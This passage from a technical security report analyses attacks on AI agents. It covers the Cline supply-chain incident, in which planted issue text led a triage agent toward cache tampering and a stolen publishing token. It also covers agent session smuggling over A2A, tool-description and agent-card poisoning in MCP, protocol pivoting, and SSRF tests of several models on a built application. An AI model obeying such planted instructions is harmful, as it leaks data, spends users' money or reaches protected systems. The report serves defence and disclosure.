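Cline's production releases were better protected because they did not use the cache and a maintainer had to approve them. The nightly job had its own stored credentials, but Khan found that these could publish production versions too. The two stores that distribute the extension, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, tie a credential to a publisher, and Cline used one publisher for both versions. The npm registry, which distributes the command-line program, can limit a credential (npm calls it a token) to one package, but Cline put its nightly and production versions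 in the same package. Anyone with the nightly credentials could therefore publish to every user without going through the production job or its approval step.

### Thirty-nine days, then thirty minutes

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's reporting channel and by email. Khan tried to reach the company three more times, the last on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

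The replacement worked for the two extension stores but not for npm. Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Its staff then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February somebody wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to hold npm and Open VSX credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

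At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The security firm StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). The release had come from a user account instead of Cline's automated process, and it lacked the signed record that normally links a package to its source code. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated version 2.3.0 at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

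### What reached users

The unauthorised version contained the same program as the previous one, plus a step that installed OpenClaw, the agent program that the AgentWorm study later tested. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's advisory, confirms that no other files changed.

Security firms disagreed about how much harm this did. Likhith called OpenClaw a "particularly dangerous payload" because it can run commands, read credentials and keep running in the background after a restart. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the release neither installed nor started that background service, and thought the incident was closer to a prank. The two accounts are compatible, since Likhith mostly describes what OpenClaw can do once somebody has set it up. Likhith also pointed to a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but Cline's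 release fetched the latest version, which presumably had the fix. Plate's assessment better describes what happened on users' machines, though Likhith's is a reasonable warning about what attackers could have delivered with the same access.

StepSecurity's figure of about 4,000 counts downloads, not people who had OpenClaw on their computers, and nobody has published a count of affected machines. Automated build systems also download packages, often onto machines that exist for a few minutes, and one computer can download the same version more than once. Plate counted 418,545 downloads of the package in the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours, so the 4,000 looks like ordinary traffic. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so some of the 4,000 downloads did install it.

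The extension was the more valuable target. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations of it, and many editors update extensions automatically. Cline checked every version published during the period against its own records and found no unauthorised releases of the extension. But if the anonymous email was accurate, someone had held a credential that could publish one until at least 9 February.

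### How the intruder got the token

No public record shows the theft itself. The explanation is assembled from steps with different degrees of support.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text could make the agent run an outsider's code | Khan's tests on a copy of the project | Demonstrated in the copy |
| Someone planted such text in Cline's own project | An archived issue from 28 January | On record |
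| Someone tampered with the shared cache | Unusual failures in nightly jobs, 31 January to 3 February | Probable |
| The intruder took the npm token from a nightly job | Consistent with the steps above | Inferred |
| The person who filed the issue also published the release | No direct evidence | Unknown |

Khan tested only the first step, using a copy of the project slightly changed to record more detail. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted code in every attempt. Khan worked out the remaining steps from Cline's configuration and earlier research on GitHub's cache. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes Khan's later statement that none of this testing took place on Cline's own repository. Khan had also noticed the failed nightly jobs and took them as a sign that somebody had already tampered with the cache. Khan thought it "unclear" whether that person had got in through the sorting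 agent, though it was the most obvious route.

The archived issue came to light only after the unauthorised release, when Michael Bargury, who investigated the case independently, found it in a public archive of GitHub activity. He described it in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Someone had filed the issue 12 days before Khan's article appeared, from an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation, and closed it about five minutes later. The planted text closely resembled Khan's tests, and Khan confirmed that the copy used for them had been publicly visible. Bargury concluded that the intruder had been watching Khan's work, which the resemblance makes likely. If so, the tests exposed the flaw even though the report was private, and researchers should test unfixed flaws where nobody else can see.

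Bargury also said, with high confidence, that the account's owner stole the credentials and published the release, probably as a demonstration. The evidence for this is weaker. Bargury's own working record, mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), rates the link between the account and the release as low confidence and leaves open whether a third person obtained the stolen token. An earlier version of the record attributed the account to Khan with medium confidence, based on timing and technique, but Bargury corrected this after Khan denied it. Much of the remaining reconstruction is also based on timing and technique.

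Cline's own account is more cautious than some of the reporting. Its advisory says that an unauthorised party used a compromised token. Its post-mortem describes the route through the cache as something an attacker "could" do, and says that a third party used the still-active token. It attributes the exposure to the flaw but does not show how the token was stolen. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) also noted that nobody had publicly confirmed the exact method, whereas The Hacker News wrote that the cache route was "exactly what happened".

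Bargury also objected that Cline's advisory rated the incident as low severity. The rating fits the release's effect on users but is too low for what the token allowed its holder to do.

### Which fixes would have stopped it

Cline could have prevented the incident without new technology by removing the agent at any point in the 27 days between Khan's report and the archived issue, which was the first known attempt to use the route. Cline admitted to Khan that its response time was "unacceptable" and said it was setting up a formal process with deadlines.

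Giving the agent fewer tools would have stopped the attack at its first step. Khan recommended letting it read files and make only the GitHub calls needed to sort issues, and Cline says any future version will be read-only and have no shell. This applies the principle of least privilege to tools, and it removes little that the agent needs, because deciding that an issue is about the login screen doesn't require running programs. The agent would still not be trustworthy, because planted text could produce a wrong label or a misleading reply, and an agent that can both see a secret and post a public comment can leak the secret without a shell.

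Cline also stopped using the cache in every job that handles publishing credentials. This protects the release process even if another job is compromised later, including one that doesn't involve AI, and it slows each release by only a few minutes. Most projects would never have known they needed this fix, so GitHub's own change was worth more than Cline's. GitHub used to let jobs started by any kind of event write to the cache, as its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains. Since June 2026, certain jobs that outsiders can start have only been able to read it. That month GitHub also began letting organisations set rules on who may start jobs and which kinds of event may start them.

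Khan's third recommendation was to publish nightly versions as a separate package, under a separate publisher, with credentials that work nowhere else. Someone who stole the nightly credentials could then have harmed only the people who had chosen the nightly version. Cline's list of completed changes does not include this step. The company may consider it less urgent now that npm releases do not depend on a stored token, but it would still help with the extension stores, where one credential covers everything a publisher offers.

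The last major change was to end publishing with long-lived tokens. Under trusted publishing, npm verifies which GitHub job is making a release, and the job receives a credential that soon expires. Likhith found that Cline's earlier releases had already used this method, but Plate points out that Cline had apparently not disabled the old one, so a long-lived token could still publish. Without such a token to steal, the intruder could not have waited until 17 February, and Cline would have had no token to revoke by mistake.

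Short-lived credentials do not protect a release job that an intruder controls while it is running. Such a job could publish an altered package with a valid credential, and the package would carry the signed record linking it to Cline's official process. That record shows where the package was built, but not that the files the job loaded had not been tampered with. A project that publishes software automatically needs both short-lived credentials and a separate cache, because they protect against different parts of the same attack.

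Replacing a credential also requires testing that the old one no longer works. Cline now runs this test instead of relying on a management page. If it had done so on 9 February, the npm release would have failed even though every earlier step of the attack had succeeded.

Users' one defence was to wait before installing new versions. StepSecurity sells a check that by default rejects package versions less than two days old. It would have blocked the Cline release, which lasted eight hours. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to make exceptions.

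### The same pattern in other projects

Security researchers had warned about the setting that lets anyone start Anthropic's component less than three weeks before Cline switched it on. Daelman of the security firm Aikido called it "extremely dangerous". Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a general pattern in which automated jobs place text from strangers in the input of an agent that holds powerful credentials and tools. Underhill (2025) covered the findings on 4 December in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*. Aikido found the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies and in Google's repository for its Gemini coding agent, and Google fixed the repository within four days. The Google agent could use only a few commands, mostly for handling issues, yet it still published secrets in a private copy with test credentials. Limiting an agent to a few tools therefore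 does not protect secrets if one of those tools can make text public.

Later work suggests that the pattern is common, though far from universal. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,392 automated jobs that use AI and confirmed 496 (3.7%) as exploitable under its assumptions, including 343 that were previously unknown. The team prioritised reporting 187 of these and received 26 replies, so Khan's difficulty in reaching Cline was not unusual. Only 21 of the 1,033 ready-made components examined offered explicit control over who could start them.

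Wang and colleagues illustrated the problem with a job that labels issues for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Six months later, Worty and Madder (2026) reported in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that they had used an injection in that job as the first step towards OpenAI's official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month. The attack resembled the one on Cline and also went through a shared cache. It was harder because OpenAI had confined the agent to a sandbox, which the researchers first had to escape, but the sandbox did not remove the connection that made the attack possible. They say they gained control over what OpenAI could publish, and OpenAI allowed them to disclose the flaw.

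Ordinary testing can miss such connections. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked real GitHub jobs that ran agents from four providers in temporary projects, and found at least one serious weakness in each provider's set-up. Of 14 attack routes that worked on GitHub, one simulated test of agent security missed 10 and two others missed all 14, mainly because they did not reproduce the files and credentials present on a real machine. A simulation of Cline's sorting agent would similarly have shown only an agent with a shell and few permissions, unless its designer had included the nightly job.

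The most serious attacks that Isbarov and colleagues found used the files of standing instructions for agents that projects often keep alongside their code, rather than the text of an issue. When a stranger proposed a change that included such a file, the agent reviewing the change loaded the file as if the project's owners had written it. Newer models increasingly resist instructions in an ordinary description, but here the surrounding software presented the stranger's text as trusted.

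A maintainer could approve each run before the agent starts. This would block these attacks whenever the maintainer refused, but it would take as much time as the approvals at ServiceNow. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 job files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's component alone. Many of those may keep the default limit on who can start the agent, which Cline had removed.

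## Agents run by different owners and the protocols between them

Cline could have found the link between its sorting agent and its nightly job by reading its own configuration. A company cannot do this with an agent someone else runs, because it knows only what the agent's owner publishes and what the agent sends. Two open standards define how agents exchange messages with other systems: MCP for tools and data sources, and A2A for other agents.

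### What the two protocols carry

MCP saves developers from building every connection themselves. Samuel Colvin, a volunteer maintainer of MCP's Python components, recalls having to write an agent's tools from scratch each time (*The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and the agent's software, called the client, requests a list of them. Each entry gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and its input format. The client normally adds this list to the model's input so that the model can choose a tool. The client then sends the server the name of the chosen tool and the model's input values, and adds the result to the model's input. Text from the server therefore reaches the model before and after a tool runs.

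An A2A exchange usually begins with an agent card, a file at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card names the agent, describes its skills and lists the addresses where other agents can contact it. A client agent then sends a message containing text, files or structured data. The remote agent can turn this message into a task with its own identifier and status. Both agents can send more messages about the task, so the remote agent can ask a question before finishing it.

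The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal workings. Companies can then work together without exposing their systems, but neither can check what the other's agent has read. At the help desk, the planner might use MCP to search the company's stock list and A2A to ask a supplier's agent when a laptop will arrive. It could not tell whether a stranger's email had influenced the supplier's answer.

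### Identity and permission

The authorisation rules in the current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, build on OAuth, a web standard that lets a program act for someone with a limited token instead of that person's password. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a client must state which server it wants a token for, and a server must check the tokens it receives. The aim is to stop a calendar service, for example, from taking a token meant for itself and using it to enter the payroll system. This works only if the service that issues the tokens supports the restriction.

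*The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes that this rule has applied since mid-2025. The July revision added a check on who issued an authorisation response and made the protocol's core stateless, so a server can handle each request without remembering earlier ones. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moved security enforcement from the protocol to the systems at each end and their developers. If so, buyers can infer little about a product's safety from its support for MCP.

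In the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), authorisation was optional and worked at the transport level. It controlled who could send a request to a server, regardless of the request's text.

A2A also relies on ordinary web security. According to *A2A Protocol*, a summary of version 1.0, production systems must use encrypted connections, and a server must authenticate every incoming request. The server also decides which of its skills each caller may use. These rules mostly protect a remote agent from its callers and give callers much less protection from a malicious remote agent.

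Version 1.0 also lets an agent stop in the middle of a task and ask for authorisation. The request can pass back along a chain of agents until it reaches someone able to decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. If an employee approves the purchase of one laptop, the developers have to ensure that the approval doesn't also cover a second. The gap is real, although AGNTCY develops identity tools for agents and so has an interest in filling it.

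Both projects mostly advise developers on how to handle untrusted content, and neither protocol can make a model follow that advice. Since 2025, MCP's specification has told developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A broader warning, published with A2A's sample code, covers everything an outside agent supplies, including its card, messages and status reports.

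### A research assistant with too many questions

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack in which a malicious remote agent attacked its client, a financial assistant that could see a user's investments and buy shares. The financial assistant used A2A to delegate research to the malicious agent, which posed as a research assistant.

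In the first demonstration, the user asked to see their portfolio and profile, then requested a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which asked a series of apparently harmless questions before replying. The financial assistant answered them, and by the time the briefing arrived, it had disclosed its standing instructions, details of its tools and the whole conversation with the user. Its log contained 17 entries between the request and the briefing.

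In the second demonstration, the user again asked for news and received it, but in between, the research assistant sent extra messages that led the financial assistant to buy 10 shares the user had not asked for. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, information the first attack could have revealed.

Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling, because the malicious agent slips extra instructions into a session between a legitimate request and its answer. Unlike a planted document, a remote agent that runs on a model can read each reply and change its approach. Users of an ordinary chat product would probably see only the final briefing. Unit 42 describes the attack as undetectable to end users, which holds during the session, but they could notice it soon afterwards because the purchase would appear in their account.

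The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gave no success rate and had not seen anyone use it outside its own tests. Unit 42 considers the barrier low because an attacker needs only to get the victim's agent to connect to a malicious one. That may be easy if the agent finds its own partners, but much harder if the owner chooses them from a short list.

Unit 42 also argues that MCP does not allow this kind of attack, because MCP servers generally keep no session history and do not run on models. Even under the stateless design adopted in July 2026, however, a server can run a model and keep its own records, and the client agent's input can accumulate everything the server has returned. Any protection comes more from how developers usually build MCP servers than from the protocol itself.

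### Protocol, application or trust

Unit 42 says its work reveals no vulnerability in A2A itself. That seems right, because the protocol delivered messages from the agent that the financial assistant had chosen to contact, and a rule against questions from remote agents would also block legitimate ones, such as a travel agent asking for a departure date.

Trusting the research assistant was a mistake, but better vetting would not fully solve the problem, because an honest company's agent can start sending harmful messages after an intruder takes it over or a planted web page misleads it.

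Most of the fault lay in the application. One agent held the user's financial details, could spend the user's money without asking, and talked to an outsider. Getting a news briefing requires neither the financial details nor the ability to spend money. If the financial assistant had sent the request through a separate component with no portfolio data or trading tool, the worst result would have been a misleading briefing, as long as the briefing did not go straight back to the agent that could trade.

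Unit 42's preferred safeguard is to have the user confirm sensitive actions outside the conversation. When an agent attempts one, the surrounding software pauses it and asks the user through a fixed part of the app or a separate notification, neither of which the model can alter. This would have let the user refuse the share purchase, but it would have prevented the disclosure only if the software also treated answers to the research assistant as sensitive, and the user would then have to approve far more actions.

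Unit 42 also recommends comparing the remote agent's messages with the user's original request and ending the session if they diverge. A share purchase is an obvious departure from a request for news, but the remote agent's questions would be harder to catch, since a researcher could plausibly ask what someone invests in before choosing which news to include. Unit 42 reports no error rates for this check, and similar judgements by models did not reliably stop control-flow hijacking.

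Its suggestion to show users what their agents are doing would help attentive users, but few people who ask for a news briefing will read 17 log entries first.

### Descriptions that contain instructions

A malicious tool provider may be able to attack a model without conversing with it. In *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), the security company Invariant Labs described tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts instructions into the description that a server supplies with a tool. The model reads the description when deciding what to do, while the user often sees little more than the tool's name. Invariant Labs warned that this could leak sensitive data and cause unauthorised actions. It named Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among those affected at the time.

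The poisoned tool need not do anything harmful itself, or even run. All the tool descriptions enter the same input, so one server's text can affect how the model uses another server's tools. In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison connected this to the confused deputy problem. He also pointed out that tools can change after a user has approved them. Instructions can be added to a description that was harmless when approved, and a client that asks for approval only once will not show the user the change.

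Agent cards have the same weakness. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes an attack on systems that insert cards directly into a model's input. Instructions in a card could lead the client agent to send a user's sensitive data to an address the attacker controls. In *One Agent to Rule Them All*, the attack likewise enters through an outside agent's card, which is copied into the delegating agent's instructions.

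A client could avoid much of this by having ordinary software choose among approved agents by skill identifier, so that the model never reads the descriptions. This would suit a help desk that deals with five known suppliers, but it would work poorly for an agent that has to find a partner nobody anticipated, because the model relies on the description to learn what an unfamiliar agent can do.

### From one protocol into the other

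An agent that uses both protocols can carry a stranger's instructions from one to the other. *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint, describes attacks that enter through one protocol and reach abilities available only through another.

Suppose the help desk's planner uses MCP to fetch a product manual in which an attacker has planted an instruction to order 500 laptops. The planner follows the instruction and uses A2A to send the order to the supplier's agent. Every check succeeds, because the planner was allowed to read the manual and the supplier's agent correctly verifies that the order came from the planner. The attacker has nonetheless gained the planner's authority to buy things.

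The preprint also describes the reverse attack, in which a malicious agent impersonates a trusted one over A2A and gains influence over MCP tools. It presents protocol pivoting as a new class of attack, but the laptop order is much like the second-order injection at ServiceNow, with a change of protocol partway through. That change matters mainly to reviewers, because one team could check the MCP connection and another the A2A connection, and neither would find anything wrong.

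The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin has pursued the same idea and describes the work in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (cited here as Syed, 2026). The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards, and has no official standing. Mohiuddin had tested the draft's scanning tool only on examples built for the purpose, and left tests on working systems for later.

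Evidence from working systems followed in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that, according to Mohiuddin, five organisations had each fixed an MCP server that sent requests to addresses supplied by an agent without properly checking where they led. The organisations were Google (CVE-2026-14540), JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Someone who misled the agent could therefore use the server to contact internal systems.

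Mohiuddin had predicted in May that if the problem was structural, teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. The JPMorgan case fits this prediction. The bank had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so the bank's developers had introduced the flaw themselves. One of their tools checked addresses against an approved list, but a companion tool fetched any address.

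Five cases found by someone looking for this flaw do not show how common it is. They also cover only the last stage of a pivot, when a misled agent makes an MCP server reach further than it should, and do not show an attack crossing from A2A to MCP in a working system. Still, the damage occurs at that last stage, and Mohiuddin says five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

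### What a signature proves

Signed identities are the most common way to decide which outside agents to trust. Version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol added a standard way to verify signatures on agent cards. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, software arranges the card's contents in a fixed order and signs them with a secret key. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the contents.

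The client also has to know whose key signed the card. Anyone can create a key and sign a card with it, so a client that accepts every valid signature will accept an attacker's. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* makes this point and adds that a valid signature shows who signed the card and that the card is intact, but not that the agent is safe or reliable.

| Situation | Would checking the card's signature catch it? |
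|---|---|
| An impostor publishes a copy of a trusted agent's card | Yes, if the client accepts only keys it already trusts |
| Someone alters a card after its owner signed it | Yes |
| The owner signs a card that contains harmful instructions | No |
| Planted text misleads the genuine agent | No |
| An intruder steals the signing key | No, until the client learns that the key is no longer valid |

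In Unit 42's demonstration, the research assistant could have presented a valid card signed in its owner's name and still asked the same questions. Unit 42 recommends signed cards but acknowledges that they do not stop anyone from subverting a trusted agent. Signed cards are more useful against impersonation, which was the central problem in BodySnatcher.

A signed card also doesn't mean that the agent has signed each message. In A2A, the caller identifies itself with credentials such as OAuth tokens, which are sent with the connection and not in the message itself. For MCP, an Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes signing every message and every tool definition. A client could then detect that a tool's description had changed since a user approved it. If the description had contained planted instructions from the beginning, the signature would only confirm that they came from the provider.

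Signing messages would help most after something has gone wrong. The Agentic AI Foundation observes that a log is only as trustworthy as whoever kept it, which is a problem when each side of a dispute keeps its own. If the supplier's agent kept a signed order for 500 laptops, the help desk's owner could hardly deny that its planner had sent it, but the supplier still would not know whether any employee had wanted the laptops.

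To establish that, the supplier's agent would need a separate approval from an employee, stating the product, the quantity and an expiry date. The employee would have to sign it through an app that the planner could not control. The planner might still be misled into ordering 500 laptops, but ordinary software at the supplier could reject the order because it would not match an approval for one laptop.

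## Model output that reaches databases and internal networks

The supplier's software could reject the order for 500 laptops because it compared the order with an approval that the planner could not write. Many back-end programs make no such comparison before using a model's text as a database query, the address of a network request, a file name or part of a web page. Unlike language models, these programs can't be persuaded to misbehave, but they carry out whatever the text specifies.

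Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that a model connected to databases or internal networks usually lets an outsider reach an existing weakness and rarely creates a new one. If so, developers should treat model output as untrusted input, like text that a stranger types into a web form.

### Old weaknesses with a model in front

The study examines eight long-known kinds of web flaw and gives documented cases for five. In one case, a shop's public chatbot looked up order numbers from customers' messages without checking whose orders they were. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. In another, the chat service DeepSeek inserted code from the model's answer into the page, where it could run in the user's browser and read session data.

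The shop's chatbot fits the argument well, because an order-tracking page with the same careless lookup would have leaked the same addresses. The argument is weaker for chatbots that write whole database queries. In one such case, the chatbot's database account could read and change every table. An outsider could ask for a table's contents in ordinary language, and the model would write a correct query for the database to run. The mistake here is letting strangers use a powerful database account through the model, rather than mishandling a value in a program. Few developers would put a box for arbitrary queries on a public web page, so this weakness came from the decision to use a model.

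*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) also describes models as intermediaries that spread and amplify old web flaws. It matches entries on OWASP's list of LLM risks to established classes of software weakness. "Improper output handling" corresponds to programs that interpret text unsafely, and "excessive agency" to missing checks on identity and permission, though a program can have either weakness without the other.

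Such flaws are common in the software that connects models to back-end services. Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All* describes an AI-powered search of more than 19,000 open-source MCP server projects. Only 4.1% of the flaws the AI identified were exploitable. Most of those let an attacker inject database commands, run their own code, or open files outside the intended folder. All three types of flaw are older than language models.

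### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server contact an address that the attacker could not reach directly. GCVE's *CWE-918* describes the flaw as a server fetching an address it has received without making sure the request goes to the expected destination. More than 6,500 catalogued flaws belong to this class.

The attack is useful because many internal services accept any request from inside the network, on the assumption that outsiders cannot connect. A public-facing server is often inside that network. If an agent on the server has a tool for fetching web addresses, anyone who can influence which address the model chooses may be able to reach those services through the server. The server is then a confused deputy whose authority comes from its location in the network.

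### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had no documented case of this attack through a model, so they built TicketOracle, an application that answers questions about concerts, to test it. Its model has one tool, which fetches any web address and returns the contents. The same computer also runs an administrative interface that can show user records and delete users or events. The interface requires no login and accepts connections only from that computer, which blocks outside users but not the assistant's tool.

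The attacker could send chat messages and post concert reviews. In four scenarios, the attacker asked the assistant directly to

- find out whether a service was running on the computer,
- retrieve user records,
- change data through the administrative interface, or
- make such a change when the interface returned an empty reply.

In the fifth scenario, the attacker planted instructions in a review, and an innocent user then asked about the concert. Each figure below is the number of successes in ten trials. In the last column, the assistant's standing instructions also listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

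| Model | Find a service | Read records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
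| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same for every model, so the choice of model affected the risk. But a model's refusal of one request was weak evidence that it would refuse another. GPT-oss never disclosed the user records when the attacker asked for them directly, yet it changed data in all ten trials where the interface confirmed the change. A developer who tested it only with direct requests for records would have missed the changes to data, which were the more destructive problem.

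Qwen and DeepSeek obeyed nearly every direct request but ignored the planted review. The review was also less useful to the attacker than its success rate on Llama suggests. In the study's example, the assistant showed the stolen records to the user, so the attacker would not have seen them. A planted instruction to delete something would have done harm even if the attacker never saw a reply.

The rules blocked every direct attack on all seven models. Against the planted review, they appeared to make GPT-oss less vulnerable and Llama more vulnerable, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the rules amplified the attack on Llama. That conclusion is doubtful because they also changed the attack in the trials with rules, adding text to the review that falsely claimed the list of permitted addresses had grown. The sample was also small. If the two set-ups were equally risky and the trials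 independent, chance would produce a gap at least as large as Llama's about 9% of the time.

The trials were not independent, because all ten took place in one conversation and the model received the earlier messages each time. Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter during the conversation, in some cases shrinking to almost a single word. A model may be more likely to repeat its previous response, whether it refused or complied, so the zeros are also somewhat uncertain. Even with independent trials, a model that complied 20% of the time would refuse ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

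The Llama result shows that rules in a prompt can fail completely. The list of permitted addresses was text in the model's input, so enforcing it depended on the model, and the model treated a stranger's review as a change to the list.

Tests on TicketOracle, a single purpose-built application, can show that a route from a public chat box to a protected interface works and how different models behave on it, but not how many real applications have such a route. TicketOracle had no safeguards outside the prompt, and the attacker guessed a conventional address and supplied it in full. The tests date from April 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend checks in the application and on the network as the stronger defences, but they tested only the rules in the prompt.

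### Flaws in working connectors

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which lets agents use databases and other services, had a server-side request forgery flaw, CVE-2026-14540. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, according to MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), a catalogue entry that Google issued.

Unlike TicketOracle, the toolbox checked its input. A tool call could supply part of a web address, and the toolbox cleaned up that part before using it. But the service at that address could reply with a redirect, an instruction to request a different address, and the toolbox followed redirects without checking where they led. A misled agent could therefore make the toolbox contact an internal system even though the original address had passed the check.

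Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10, while Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-14540* lists 6.1 under an older version of the scoring system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on 31 July, the day the entry appeared. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* that version 1.5.0 fixed the flaw, which matches the range of affected versions in Google's entry.

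According to Stanciuc, the fix added lists of allowed and blocked network addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding. In DNS rebinding, a domain name points to a harmless computer when software checks it and to an internal one when the software connects. Both protections apply to the computer that the request finally reaches, which the earlier check had left out.

The same toolbox had a more basic version of the problem in a tool for fetching healthcare records. That tool accepted a full web address from the caller without checking it. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) records that the flaw could also expose credentials, so sending a request to the wrong place can be harmful even if the reply contains nothing of interest.

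A less severe flaw, CVE-2026-97228, affected a connector from the security company Rapid7. The connector retrieves a company's records of its devices and their security weaknesses so that a model can analyse them, according to Anthropic's *Rapid7 Bulk Export*. Antipov reports that the flaw, which scored 2.7 for severity, let someone insert material into a query written in GraphQL, a language for requesting data from a service. These details come from a brief news report rather than Rapid7, so they are less certain than those of Google's flaw.

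Antipov does not explain the low score. It may be low because the connector already exports this data in bulk, so an altered query might gain an attacker little. But the connector needs a powerful key. According to Rapid7's *Bulk export policies, remediations, and vulnerabilities with the API*, the key must either cover the whole organisation or belong to a platform administrator. Customers cannot make the connector safer by giving it a weaker key, so the connector itself has to control which queries it sends.

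The internet security company Akamai found a similar injection flaw in the MCP server for the Apache Doris database (CVE-2025-66335). It also found missing authentication and exposed data in MCP servers for two other database products, and attributes all three problems to weak checks at the back end.

### Templates and parameter checks

Suppose a help desk customer asks about an invoice. In the riskiest design, the model writes a database query and the database runs it. In a safer design, the developer writes a fixed query template that finds one customer's invoices between two dates, and the model supplies only the customer number and the dates. This is a parameterised query, so the database cannot run these values as commands.

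Parameterised queries offer little protection if the model writes the query, because the unsafe part may be the command and not a value. If a product needs the model to write queries, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that ordinary software analyse each query's structure and reject any that contain destructive operations or use a table not on an approved list. Query templates are easier to check, but they cover only the questions a developer anticipated.

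The same approach works for network requests. TicketOracle's model could have supplied a concert's ID and left the application to build the address. Weaviate, which fixed the same flaw as Google, limited the relevant settings to Google's own service addresses.

Software outside the model then has to check the values. A customer number should have the right format, and a date range should not cover 40 years if the help desk only needs one year. Ready-made checks may not be enough. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that most of the checks in Guardrails AI, a toolkit for screening model input and output, did not apply to their attacks, though one for database queries did.

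A check must also refuse any request it cannot decide on. Google's toolbox let administrators restrict an agent to approved datasets in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Before running a query, the toolbox had BigQuery list the datasets the query would use. For some unusual queries, BigQuery returned an empty list, and the toolbox let those queries run. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-14538* explains that a logged-in attacker could then learn the structure of forbidden datasets and read some data through outside connections.

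### Well formed but unauthorised

Suppose customer 3071 asks for customer 4182's invoices. The model selects the right template, both customer numbers are valid, and the query only reads data. The database accepts the query because it specifies which invoices to fetch but not who is asking. The shop chatbot that gave out delivery addresses had the same fault.

A read-only database account prevents a misled model from deleting or altering records, but it would not stop this request, which only reads. Most agents that answer questions need no more than read access. However, the back end has to enforce this restriction. A reviewer who looked only at TicketOracle's tool might have called it read-only, because it could send only the type of web request meant for reading, but the administrative interface accepted those requests as orders to delete.

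To stop customer 3071 from reading customer 4182's invoices, the back end has to apply customer 3071's permissions. The application should take the customer's identity from the login session, never from the model's text, and the database should return only records that customer may see. The query for the invoices would then return nothing, however the model worded it.

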